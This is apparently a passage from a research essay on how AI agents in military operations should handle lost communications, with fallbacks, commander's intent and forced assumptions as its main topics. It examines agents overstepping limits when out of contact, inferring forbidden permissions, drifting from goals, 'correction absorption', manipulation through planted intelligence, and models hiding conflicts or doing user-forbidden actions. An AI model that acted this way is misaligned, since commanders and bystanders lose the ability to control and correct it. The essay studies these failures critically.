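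The conditions for opening the letter are very strict. A submarine on patrol stays hidden by not transmitting, so its commander can receive messages but can't ask questions. In *United Kingdom*, Gower (2019), a retired rear admiral who oversaw policy on Britain's nuclear communications, describes a long and exhaustive process that the commander must complete before opening the letter. According to Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear weapons, one of the last checks is whether BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme has been silent for several days. A civilian broadcast is useful evidence because it can continue when the navy's own transmitters fail.

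An earlier procedure, in place in 1983, was quicker. Commanders of the older Polaris submarines were to act after an evident attack on Britain or four hours without any naval transmissions from the country. Even then, they had to open a letter from the head of the fleet first, which gave the conditions for opening the prime minister's letter.

A slow trigger suits the submarine because it can wait while hidden, and a launch prompted by a radio failure would be catastrophic. Gower notes that the missiles are normally at several days' notice to fire. The convoy has only minutes to act, and a wrong turn would do far less harm, so its trigger can be looser.

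The contents of the letters are less certain. The reported options are to retaliate, not to retaliate, to join American or Australian command if possible, or to use the commander's own judgement. The journalist Tom Pashby reported in *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* (2026) that the Ministry of Defence holds no information on the options. He later reported in *Cabinet Office declines to share information it holds about PM’s nuke orders* (2026) that the Cabinet Office does hold some but has refused to release it on national security grounds.

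If the list is right, only the orders to retaliate or not to retaliate come close to telling the commander what to do. An order to join an ally requires the commander to find out whether that ally still has a working command. "Use your own judgement" leaves the decision to the commander without saying what it should be. A prime minister might reasonably write this to an experienced officer who has a trained crew to consult, but an agent given the same order would be authorised to act on whatever assumption it made.

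The letters have no known time limit and stay in force until a new prime minister's letters replace them. The Ministry of Defence (2019) has refused to disclose how a new letter reaches a submarine already at sea, so outsiders can't tell how long a commander might carry a previous prime minister's instructions. A short expiry would make the letters useless, because they are meant for a time when nobody may be left to renew them. The convoy's permissions can safely expire because its headquarters will probably still exist in the morning and be able to renew them.

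The other large difference is that only the prime minister knows what the letter contains. Gower explains that this secrecy helps deterrence, since an enemy can never rule out retaliation. But it also means that nobody else can check the wording before a commander has to rely on it. The convoy's commander should instead share the fallback within the unit and ask a colleague to look for ways to misread it.

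The submarines also have no permissive action links, which are locks that stop a crew from arming a nuclear weapon without a code from higher command. Gower infers that each submarine sails with everything it needs to launch, so the crew's discipline and the procedure for opening the letter have to prevent an unauthorized launch. Planners shouldn't trust a language model as they would a crew, so the convoy needs a lock in software outside the model.

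### Where fallbacks fall short

The fallback for a broken bridge doesn't help if the village road has flooded too. Petraeus and Flanagan say commanders should also specify what a machine should do in conditions they did not anticipate. For the convoy, this might be to return to the last safe stopping place and keep trying the radio. A general rule like this at least gives the agent an approved action, though in some situations stopping does more harm than going on.

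Two fallbacks can also conflict. The convoy's permission requires it to turn back if people are in the village road, but a standing rule for all convoys might require trucks to halt when they see civilians ahead. Planners can rank the rules, as Skydio does by putting danger to people above the ordinary return flight. Software can also compare the rules before departure. Ten fallbacks make only 45 pairs to check, though some conflicts appear only at a particular place or when three conditions occur together.

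Even a clear rule doesn't help if the agent misjudges whether it applies. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, argues that autonomy is most useful when communications are lost, but that the fragility of AI models is also most dangerous then, because no person can step in. The paper is about lethal attacks, but a convoy's agent could likewise mistake a damaged bridge for a destroyed one. Planners can choose triggers that simple instruments can check, such as a measured gap in the road surface, and require two independent signs before the agent takes the riskier course. This reduces mistakes but doesn't eliminate them, so a fallback that does little harm when wrongly used is better than one that depends on perfect recognition.

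Predictable fallbacks can help both friendly forces and the enemy. *Initial Assessment of LC2L Procedures*, a NASA paper on aircraft that lose their control link, treats being predictable to other traffic as a basic requirement. In war, an enemy who knows that a jammed drone flies back towards its operator can wait along its route. Commanders can let the agent vary its route, and they can also share fallbacks with their own forces while keeping them secret from the enemy. But the trucks carry the fallbacks, and an enemy who captures a truck may be able to read them. The agent should therefore carry only the fallbacks it needs for that night, and the commander should change them often.

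Broadly worded fallbacks often leave the agent to decide the unforeseen cases they were meant to cover. "If the bridge is down, use a suitable road" applies to every road on the map but doesn't settle whether the one through the village is suitable. Pu and colleagues found that vague details led to more failures than missing ones, which is a reason to be wary of such wording. In *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026), US Air Force test pilot Greg Search objects to similar wording in aircraft manuals, because "expect the unexpected" is too vague to be worth writing down. Search gives the example of an uncrewed aircraft patrolling an area when one corner becomes unavailable. A human pilot would adjust the route slightly, but an agent might start cutting across the area to cover more ground.

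Search also argues against rigid scripts. Ordinary uncrewed aircraft already follow fixed actions when they lose contact, and Search argues that forces pay for an agent because it can find solutions its operator didn't expect. Operators should therefore judge surprising behaviour on its merits. This is reasonable while someone is watching. In one of Search's own test flights, an aircraft made an inappropriate turn and was put on a heading planned beforehand, but an operator who has lost contact can't intervene that way.

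A fallback can leave room for improvisation if the commander fixes only what matters. The convoy's agent could choose its speed on the detour, the spacing between trucks and where to pull over, but it could use only the permitted roads. Before departure, planners can test the wording by giving it to several people and running the agent on it many times, with different maps and bridge damage. If the people or the agent's runs choose different roads, and the difference would matter to the commander, the fallback still has a gap.

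## Inferring the answer from the commander's intent

When no fallback covers a gap and nobody replies, the agent can still try to work out what its commander would have said. Officers do this when they lose contact, and some writers think agents should do it too. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Subordinates who lose contact may fill gaps in their orders from the commander's intent.
2. What justifies this is that they understand the mission as the commander does, are competent, have the commander's trust and will answer for what they do.
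3. An agent can have enough of these qualities.
4. So an agent that loses contact may fill gaps from the intent as well.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. But the argument is much stronger when the orders don't say how to do something than when they don't say whether it is allowed.

### How well officers read intent

Army doctrine supports the first premise by letting subordinates act on the commander's intent, but it doesn't show that they read the intent correctly. Shattuck's *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* reports a study of four US Army battalions. In each battalion, four company commanders received their battalion commander's intent and then two situation reports. The battalion commanders said how they expected their subordinates to respond, and later judged the actual responses. The responses matched the intent in 17 of 32 cases (53 per cent), and three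 of those matches were coincidences.

With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 36 to 69 per cent. A response can also work even if it differs from what the commander expected. But if officers with the same doctrine and the same commander match the commander's expectations only about half the time, shared understanding can't fully justify letting them act. Armies also accept the risk because a unit that does nothing may do worse than one that acts, and because a particular officer is accountable for the choice.

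This partly helps the case for agents, since an agent wouldn't have to read intent perfectly to do as well as an officer. But it would still need whatever else justifies the officer's freedom to act.

### Which principles a machine can meet

Hepworth and colleagues make the fullest case that an agent can have enough of these qualities. They want to replace "meaningful human control", the usual standard in debates about military robots, with "meaningful human command". By control they mean direct oversight by an operator who can intervene. Under command, the machine would work like a subordinate under mission command. They argue that constant supervision gives the enemy a link to attack and loses much of the speed that makes autonomy useful.

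They revise a 2020 assessment, published by the Association of the United States Army, in which R. J. Bunker judges which principles of mission command apply to machines.

| Principle | Bunker's rating | Revised rating |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Depends on context | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | Depends on context | Yes |
| Mission orders | Depends on context | Yes |
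| Disciplined initiative | Depends on context | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

Bunker also rated machines as capable of competence, which the revision leaves out.

The lack of mutual trust may matter less than it seems. A machine can't trust its commander, but Hepworth and colleagues think the commander's confidence in the machine may be enough if the machine is reliable and people oversee it. Trust helps a junior officer partly by removing the fear of punishment for an honest mistake, and an agent doesn't need that.

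The "yes" for shared understanding is harder to accept. Hepworth and colleagues concede that researchers have measured only how well people understand machines, and that nobody has defined a machine's understanding in this setting. Search adds that an operator can expect a human wingman to assume what any reasonable person would, but an agent with ten thousand years of perfect training data could still make an error because of a bug in its latest update. A commander's confidence in an agent may therefore no longer be justified after an update.

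### The casualty vehicle

The revised ratings are based partly on recent progress in AI and partly on a fictional story. In the story, an attack leaves a soldier unconscious and needing urgent surgery, and enemy air defences rule out air evacuation. The commander puts the soldier on an uncrewed ground vehicle, which offers three routes to the field hospital. The fastest crosses open ground, another follows a track partly covered by trees, and the best hidden is so steep that the vehicle might run out of power.

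The commander chooses the track and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. If leaving the planned route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time, the vehicle must "notify me with a recommendation".

The ground is dry and the vehicle raises more dust than expected, so it slows down and tells the commander. This adds 2 to 3 per cent to the journey. Then it finds a fallen tree across the track, and the way round would add 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, finds that the message has not got through, and takes the detour at once. The commander receives the news while the vehicle is still on the detour, notes that it has exceeded its limit, and approves, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

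The vehicle had no programmed response to a fallen tree and a lost communications link occurring together. It inferred that the commander would rather have the soldier arrive slightly late than wait at the tree for an answer, and it built a new plan from actions it could already perform. Hepworth and colleagues describe this as disciplined initiative.

The inference is good, but the case is easy. The commander presumably limited delay because delay could kill the soldier, and waiting at the tree might well take longer than driving round it, so breaking the limit served the commander's reason for setting it. A ban on the village road would be different, because it would protect people who gain nothing from the ammunition delivery.

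The order is also unclear on the main point, because "notify me" could mean "tell me" or "wait for my answer". On the first reading, the vehicle obeyed as far as its radio allowed and needed no further authority, but on the second, it gave itself that authority when the link failed. Hepworth and colleagues seem to have the second reading in mind, since they write that losing contact requires the vehicle to use more freedom and relax the commander's constraints. An enemy who knew this could jam the link to make the vehicle relax those constraints.

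*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes the opposite rule, under which an agent that misses a scheduled check-in may take only reversible actions until contact returns. In the casualty story, the commander approves the detour afterwards, but the same people wrote both the vehicle's decision and the commander's reply.

### Inferring a method and inferring a permission

Suppose the convoy's statement of intent is "get ammunition there before dawn". The agent can use this to settle many questions about how to make the trip. If the order allows two detours, the agent should take the faster one. If one truck breaks down, the agent should probably leave it and carry on with the other four. In each case the agent infers a method by choosing among actions that are already allowed.

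The same sentence favours the village road, because it is the quickest. But suppose the commander has spent months winning the villagers' goodwill and doesn't want military trucks there at night. The commander left this out of the intent because everyone at headquarters knows it. An agent that chose the village road would be wrongly inferring a permission, which means concluding that an action is allowed because it serves the purpose.

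The order's stated purpose is poor evidence of permission. Commanders don't need to forbid useless actions, so most of the actions they do forbid would otherwise look useful. A commander who wanted the delivery before dawn would state the same purpose whether the village was open or closed, so reading it leaves the agent's estimate that the road is permitted at 0.7.

A defender of inference can reply that what the intent leaves out is evidence too. Suppose a commander who had closed the village would mention the villagers 60 per cent of the time, and one who had left it open would mention them 10 per cent of the time. If the intent doesn't mention them, the chance that the road is permitted is

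0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.84.

That is above 0.8, the point at which the village road beats the detour in the earlier calculation. But the result depends on the commander's habits. If a commander who had closed the village would mention the villagers only 20 per cent of the time, the chance is 0.72 and the detour is still better. An officer who has served under the commander for a year has some basis for estimating that percentage, but the agent may have only a few old orders to go on. Statements of intent are also short by design, so they provide little extra evidence.

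The distinction between method and permission has its own problem because orders leave almost everything unmentioned. The convoy's order doesn't say that the trucks may reverse, cross a kerb or switch off their headlights. If the agent needed express permission for each of these, it couldn't carry out the order. Every choice of method therefore includes a small assumption about what is allowed.

Planners can still set workable limits based on who would suffer from a mistake. The agent could assume permission for ordinary driving that affects only the convoy, but would need a person's authority for anything that puts outsiders at risk. The village would then stay off-limits unless a person authorized entry. The drones in Corbett's scenario have little to infer because planners give them a list of key tasks.

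A standing rule can also forbid what an order seems to require. Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*, simulated a military checkpoint with four gates. In one example, a user orders all drones and vehicles to the east gate at once, but a written policy requires at least one at each gate. Sending everything would best serve the order's apparent purpose but leave the other three gates unwatched. Their software retrieves the three written policies most similar to the command and gives them to the language model before it plans.

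This is a sensible precaution, but it works only if somebody has written the rule down in words similar enough for the search to find it. If the commander is concerned for the villagers but nobody has written that down, the search will miss it. Solanki and colleagues also have a "judge" check the plan before the machines act on it, but the judge is the same model with different instructions, so it may repeat the planner's misreading.

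### How an agent can lose the intent

In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, the philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2026) argues that agents also change the purpose they are given. She describes how an agent built on a language model breaks a commander's goal into sub-goals, then reorders or replaces them as the situation changes. An agent told to maintain air superiority over a sector might set itself sub-goals for surveillance, identifying threats and coordinating interceptions. If communications failed, it might drop some of these and write new ones, thereby reinterpreting what the commander wanted.

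An agent that breaks an order into sub-goals may reach a bad result through reasonable steps. Suppose the convoy's order does include "keep good relations with the villagers". The agent might turn this into "do not harm villagers", then into "avoid people on the road". At three in the morning the road is empty, so the agent drives five loaded trucks past the villagers' homes. This meets the last sub-goal, but the noise could wake the villagers and damage the relations the order was meant to protect.

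The agent's memory makes its reading of the commander's intent harder to predict. Davidovic notes that an agent may respond differently to two situations that look the same to an observer, because it remembers something the observer doesn't know about. The observer then can't easily tell whether the agent knew more or made a mistake.

Davidovic writes about lethal operations, mainly about agents that combine sensor data and manage battles. She measures them against "context-appropriate human judgment and control", the standard in the current draft from the UN talks on autonomous weapons. She argues that this standard requires, at a minimum, that human judgment be a key part of the explanation and justification of what happened.

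Her minimum is a useful test for the convoy, even though the convoy is not a weapon. If the trucks take the detour, the commander's order explains why they are there. If they take the village road, the commander's purpose explains their hurry, but only the agent's inference explains why they were in the village. The agent can therefore meet her minimum when it infers how to carry out an order, but it has trouble doing so when it infers that something is permitted.

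She answers three objections:

- People exercise judgment when they build and test the agent. She replies that once the agent has rebuilt its sub-goals, neither the developers' intent nor the commander's can adequately explain the outcome.
- People can supervise the agent while it works. She replies that no person could follow so many decisions in real time, so the supervisor would have to be another AI system that makes its own interpretations. A convoy with a dead link has no human supervisor anyway.
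- A person makes the final decision to attack. She compares this to a prosecutor who charges an innocent suspect because the police left out an alibi. The explanation for the wrongful charge is mostly in what the police chose to pass on.

The comparison with the prosecutor also applies once the link returns. If the agent reports that the village road is clear and is the only way to arrive by dawn, headquarters may approve the route without learning that the agent saw lights in the windows.

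The best reply to Davidovic is that officers also rebuild intent. Mission command requires them to turn a purpose into tasks and change those tasks when the plan fails, and the company commanders in Shattuck's study often made decisions their superiors did not expect. Rebuilding intent therefore disqualifies an agent only if the agent does it less predictably than an officer or its errors are harder to correct. Davidovic gives reasons to expect this, such as the randomness of language models and the effects of memory, but she supports them with hypothetical cases, not measurements.

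An enemy can also influence how an agent interprets an order. The first of the six failures that Sahoo lists is "interpretive divergence", in which the agent understands a command differently from the operator. The command is genuine, but planted intelligence, false sensor signals or instructions hidden in other text can change how the agent interprets it. Someone who wanted the trucks in the village could spread a false report that the detour was mined. The agent would then have even more reason to think that going through the village served the order's purpose.

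Another of these failures is "correction absorption", where an agent accepts a correction but hardly changes what it does. In an invented example, a surveillance drone is told to disregard a false target and acknowledges the instruction, but moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time elsewhere. A commander who lets an agent act on its own interpretation while out of contact relies on being able to correct it afterwards, and this failure would remove that protection.

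An agent's choices may not reveal whether it has misread the commander's intent. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, describe an agent that reorders priorities across several levels of command. It might produce the same output whether it had new intelligence or had misunderstood the intent. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and conclude that current testing has no criterion for distinguishing legitimate adaptation from a drifting goal.

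They also warn that an agent uses whatever authority its tools give it, even if no commander explicitly granted it. If the convoy's route planner accepts the village road, one misreading is enough to send the trucks there. Richard and colleagues think testers can support narrower claims, for example that software checks each high-consequence action against a formal rule before the agent carries it out. Software can keep trucks out of a marked area, but it can't verify that their route serves the commander's intent, because a goal written in ordinary language is too imprecise for such a check.

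### Judgment and responsibility

An infantry officer's account bears on whether competence and responsibility can carry over to a machine. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a battle in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. His Ranger platoon had been fighting for twenty hours. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

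He concludes that machines should advise on lethal decisions in close ground combat but never make them. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers judge which from context and behaviour, while software compares patterns of pixels with patterns it has learned, which he regards as computing rather than judging. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them.

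Ramos's own story is awkward evidence for this claim. An experienced leader had working radios, air support and several sources that agreed, and he still made the wrong decision. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between those sources might have changed the outcome. In the *Harvard National Security Journal*, Heller (2023) objects that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who perceives accurately and reasons well. The fair comparison is with real officers, who are tired and under fire. The mistake in Khowst was about the facts on the ground, not a commander's intent, so the case can't show whether people or machines are better at inferring intent.

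The stronger part of his account is that he took responsibility afterwards. He could do so because he had made the decision, and an agent can't take responsibility in that way. Hepworth and colleagues answer that responsibility never rested on one person's control of a machine, and that a chain of people always leads to the machine's use. They would hold the military unit accountable through its established system of command.

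Inferring the answer from the commander's intent works well if the agent infers only how to do what the commander has allowed. A commander who allowed detours can answer for the agent's decision to take one. If the agent infers that something is allowed, the commander has to answer for a choice that no person considered. A commander also answers for a lieutenant who oversteps, but the lieutenant made a decision and can be questioned and punished for it. Developers and commanders could agree beforehand who answers for an agent's inferences, but a person still wouldn't have made the decision.

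### Testing agents against officers

Much of this disagreement is about how well agents read intent, which a test could measure. Shattuck recommends his method as a cheap exercise that any battalion or brigade could run, and it would need only small changes:

1. A commander writes an order and a statement of intent, then privately records the answers to a set of gaps. Some concern method and others permission.
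2. Trained officers and the agent receive the same order, background papers and situation reports, and can't contact the commander.
3. Each says what they would do and what they are assuming.
4. The commander judges the responses without knowing which came from the agent.

The testers should report errors about permission separately. Sahoo proposes a similar comparison, in which operators write down what they mean by each instruction and a hostile team manipulates the agent's surroundings. The score is

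1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N) / N,

where each d measures how far the agent's reading is from the intended one, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. An average can hide the worst mistakes. An agent that reads 95 instructions perfectly and 5 completely wrongly scores 0.95, and so does one that misreads all 100 slightly. If the five include a ban on entering a village, the first agent is much more dangerous.

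Testers should also reword the orders. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) separates the variation in a model's responses into what is due to the purpose of a request, its wording and the model's own randomness. Suppose testers give an agent two orders, one for a fast delivery and one for a quiet delivery, each in two wordings. The agent chooses the village road in 90 per cent of runs with one wording of the fast order, 50 per cent with the other, and 10 per cent with either wording of the quiet order. The total variance is 0.24, of which 0.09 comes from the purpose, 0.02 from the wording and 0.13 from randomness. The agent responds to the purpose, but more than half of the variation in its choice of road is random.

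A useful test would have to be much larger than the study of four battalions. Distinguishing a match rate of 53 per cent from one of 70 per cent would take about 130 cases each for officers and agents. Showing with reasonable confidence that an agent breaks bans less than 1 per cent of the time would take about 300 cases without a violation. Those cases would have to differ from one another, because an agent might get one case right every time and still break bans in others.

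The commander should do the judging, not another language model. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised AI judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent.

No published study appears to have compared how well AI agents and officers infer answers from military orders. If agents matched officers on questions of method but more often assumed they were allowed to do something forbidden, commanders would have good reason to let them infer how to act but not what they are permitted to do. If agents did as well as officers on both, the main argument against letting them infer permissions would be about responsibility. Another would be about scale, because one officer's misreading usually affects one unit, while fifty convoys running the same model could all drive into the wrong villages on the same night.

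## When waiting does harm and an assumption cannot be avoided

An agent that can't get an answer or safely infer one is often right to stop until the link returns, but stopping isn't always safe. An aircraft that circles while it waits for instructions will eventually run out of fuel. A convoy halted on an open road becomes an easier target the longer it stays there. An air defence crew that waits to be sure about an incoming missile may not act before it arrives.

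Driverless cars faced a mild version of this problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before they go. One car doing this causes little harm, but the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and so many cars asked at once that replies fell behind and the delays added to the traffic jams. The outage also took down mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), which warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could become an obstruction in an earthquake, flood or fire.

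*Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations* (Jacobsen, Wester and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar risk in automated ports. If a port's AI loses contact with its human supervisors and stops docking ships, the ships queue and waste fuel. If it keeps to its old schedule instead, it may ignore worsening weather or a ship that urgently needs to dock.

### Four conditions for a forced assumption

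An assumption is forced only if four conditions all hold:

1. The gap changes what the agent should do.
2. No answer can come in time.
3. No fallback covers the gap.
4. Every available course, including waiting, presupposes an answer.

The fourth condition means that every option the agent has, including waiting, will be a serious mistake under at least one possible answer to its question.

Many gaps that look forced fail at least one of these tests.

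| Situation | Why the assumption isn't forced | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| The order doesn't name the person who signs for the ammunition | The answer doesn't affect the journey | Drive on and ask on arrival |
| The bridge is down, but both remaining roads share their first ten minutes | An answer may still come in time | Ask while driving |
| A driverless car reaches a dark traffic light | It has an approved rule | Treat the junction as a four-way stop |
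| The bridge is down, and the order allows a detour that arrives before dawn | The detour is acceptable whether or not the village is open | Take the detour |

An agent can also create the emergency itself by asking too late. It might notice a gap in its orders an hour before it must act but first call headquarters with only a minute left, when no answer can come in time. A reviewer should therefore check when the agent could first have asked. Faster software may make such cases more common. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that AI targeting shortens the time people have to intervene.

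### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) contains the British board of inquiry's findings.

The battery's crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado descended, the Patriot system displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The system sent an electronic "friend or foe" query and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

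The system had detected only an object on a certain flight path that didn't answer a query. Its software classed the object as a missile, using criteria based on many anti-radiation missiles around the world. The board considered these criteria too broad for the known threat from Iraq. The crew assumed the classification was correct. The missing reply could have meant a missile or a friendly aircraft whose transponder, the device that answers such queries, had broken. The board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had failed without its aircrew knowing.

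The battery also had few ways to check. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. Nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used, and the board thought the poor communications might have contributed to that. The board also thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

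The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that these problems went beyond one battery. A Patriot unit could be "very much alone" on the battlefield, and its link to battalion headquarters was sometimes weak. The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of war, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

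That ratio makes even a small error rate dangerous. Suppose the software recognised every real missile but wrongly classed one friendly flight in 1,000 as a missile. It would have raised 41 false alarms and nine true ones, so friendly aircraft would have triggered about four in five alarms. The error rate is hypothetical, and the nine were a different kind of missile from the one displayed that night, but a crew that trusted every alarm would have been taking a large risk.

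| Condition | Did it hold for the Patriot crew? |
|---|---|
| The gap changed what they should do | Yes. They should fire at a missile but not at a friendly aircraft |
| No answer could come in time | Unclear. They had a minute and a poor link, but the radar might have settled it |
| No fallback covered the gap | No. An approved self-defence rule covered anti-radiation missiles |
| Every course presupposed an answer | Yes, by the end of the minute. Holding fire would have been a serious mistake if the object was a missile |

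The second condition is unclear because the board found that, if the crew had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The board did not establish whether this would have happened within the minute.

The third condition failed, so the crew's assumption was not strictly forced. They followed a rule that their superiors had approved but that relied on a bad classification. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence by the crew. Long before the Tornado took off, the people who wrote the criteria had assumed that an object with this flight path and no reply must be a missile. The crew had been trained not to question that assumption and had only a minute to do so. Such time pressure is one reason some rules on autonomous weapons make exceptions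 for defensive systems.

### The detour floods

The convoy's agent can also be forced to make an assumption. Suppose the trucks take the detour and find it under water. The link is down, no fallback covers a flood, and the company still needs its ammunition before dawn. The agent has three options left.

It can use the village road, which is still worth 100 if headquarters permits it and −200 if not. It can halt, which is worth −150 either way, because the company runs short and the trucks sit exposed. Or it can leave the load in its trailers at the edge of the village. If the road is open to military traffic, soldiers can drive through and collect the load late, which is worth 20. If the road is closed, they can't easily reach the load, and the ammunition sits near the people the ban protects, which is worth −60.

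| Course | Value if permitted | Value if forbidden | Average at a 0.7 chance of permission | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village road | 100 | −200 | 10 | 140 |
| Load left at the village edge | 20 | −60 | −4 | 80 |
| Halt | −150 | −150 | −150 | 250 |

The average, which is the expected value used in the earlier calculations, favours the road. Regret, as in Tang and colleagues' measure, is how far a choice falls short of the best one. If headquarters permits the road, leaving the load at the edge earns 20 instead of a possible 100, a regret of 80. If headquarters forbids the road, driving through earns −200 instead of a possible −60, a regret of 140. An agent that minimises its largest possible regret therefore leaves the load at the edge.

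With p as the chance of permission, the two courses have the same expected value when

100p − 200(1 − p) = 20p − 60(1 − p), so 220p = 140, and p ≈ 0.64.

Expected value favours the road if the probability is above 0.64 and the edge if it is below. The agent's estimate of 0.7 is only slightly above this threshold, so a small error would reverse the choice.

Expected value works well if the probabilities are about right and the commander is willing to trade a serious loss on one night for gains on others. That might suit a force that makes the same choice hundreds of times, but it suits a single village less well, because its people bear the loss and don't share in the gains.

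Ignoring probabilities protects the regret rule from overconfident estimates but also prevents it from using strong evidence. At a 0.95 chance of permission, the rule still picks the edge, even though the road is worth 85 on average and the edge only 16.

The regret rule also depends on which options the agent lists. Suppose the agent adds the option of racing through the village at full speed, worth 200 if permitted and −400 if forbidden. The largest regret for the edge rises to 180, because it now falls 180 short of the best result if the road is open. The largest regret for the ordinary village road stays at 140, so the agent switches to the road. The reckless option has a largest regret of 340, so the agent never chooses it, but listing it has changed the decision. Planners who use this rule should therefore fix the list of options themselves.

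The edge is the better choice here. The margin in favour of the road is thin, and the 0.7 is a guess that nobody has checked. The agent has to assume something, but that doesn't entitle it to assume the road is permitted. The earlier precaution of leaving a possibly forbidden action off the list until someone permits it also rules out the road.

A strict commander might object that the agent also needs permission to put ammunition beside a village, because that endangers outsiders too. The agent could then only halt, which is worse than using the village edge whichever answer is true. A commander who wants to avoid this should state in the order which course is least bad when a convoy has no approved ones left.

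If the trucks can reach the village edge by a permitted road, the agent should keep calling headquarters on the way, because an answer is still worth 42.

### Whether the agent can undo its choice

The calculation so far treats each choice as final, but leaving the trailers is reversible. If headquarters says "yes" ten minutes later, the trucks can hook them up again and drive on. They can't undo driving through if headquarters says "no" afterwards.

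Suppose a late "yes" would raise the value of leaving the load at the edge from 20 to 80, and r is the chance that an answer arrives soon enough for this. The edge is then worth

0.7 × (20 + 60r) + 0.3 × (−60) = −4 + 42r.

This is more than 10, the value of the road, if r is above one third. Even an agent that considers only expected value should then choose the edge, because that choice lets it use a late answer if one arrives.

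Researchers on software agents have tried to define when an action is reversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those the agent can make up for, and those it can't. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, the ability to restore it without help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. Driving through the village fails the third requirement as soon as someone there sees it, and leaving the trailers fails it once someone finds them.

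Undoing an action can also do new harm. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file wiped out work that someone else had added since. Similarly, if the trucks take the load away again after soldiers have set off to collect it, the soldiers may risk their lives to reach an empty field. An action can also be reversible in principle but take too long to reverse. For example, a truck that needs an hour to back out of a narrow lane may not be able to turn round before dawn. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) therefore examines whether an agent can undo an action within a set budget, and suggests that the agent consult a person first if it can't.

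These labels are less certain than they look. Sufi rated 148 software tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. Only 75 of the ratings matched the project's draft labels, and most of the others were stricter. The project's software treats any action it doesn't recognise as irreversible, which is a sensible default for a convoy too.

### An assumption can be forced without being hidden

The agent at the flooded detour has to assume something about the village, but it can record that assumption without a working link or anyone's permission, and without slowing the trucks. Radio silence may delay the report, and a sudden attack may leave time to write only afterwards, but the agent should still keep a record.

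Whether an assumption was reasonable and whether the agent disclosed it are separate matters. If the agent reports a bad guess, headquarters may still have time to correct it. Reporting is useful even when the guess is good, because otherwise nobody learns that the order had a gap, and the agent on the next convoy may guess differently.

Current models can't be relied on to disclose such choices unprompted. Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, gave three models conflicting instructions, one from a user's stored preferences and one from a written procedure, without establishing which took priority. In the 887 runs where a model settled the conflict by issuing a command, 98.8 per cent of the responses contained only the command. In 89 per cent of all 1,383 runs, the model disclosed nothing about the conflict.

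The models were fairly small, and Pandey notes that a command in this format has no place for an explanation. The result is therefore better evidence of a defect in the software than of any tendency to conceal. But the convoy's route planner has the same defect, since its field for minor roads has no place for an explanation either.

Pandey also tested the effect of adding a general instruction that the written procedure must always take precedence. With this instruction, one model, GPT-OSS-20B, carried out actions that the user had forbidden in 90 per cent of the relevant runs, up from 28 per cent, and stopped to ask less often. An order such as "the delivery takes priority over everything else" could have a similar effect on an AI agent in a convoy.

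A model's private reasoning is no substitute for a report. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) describes a shopping agent that noted in its reasoning that it could cancel only a whole order, not a single item. It didn't tell the customer, who agreed to the cancellation without knowing this. A good result also doesn't show that the agent noticed its instructions were unclear. In several ambiguous tasks in *AgentAbstain*, no model pointed out the ambiguity, and some happened to pick the safer reading.

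People also act on unstated assumptions. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship's data link and friend-or-foe system had been failing for weeks, but the crew wrongly believed both were working. If someone had written "we are assuming the friend-or-foe system works" on the night's plan, a colleague could have challenged it.

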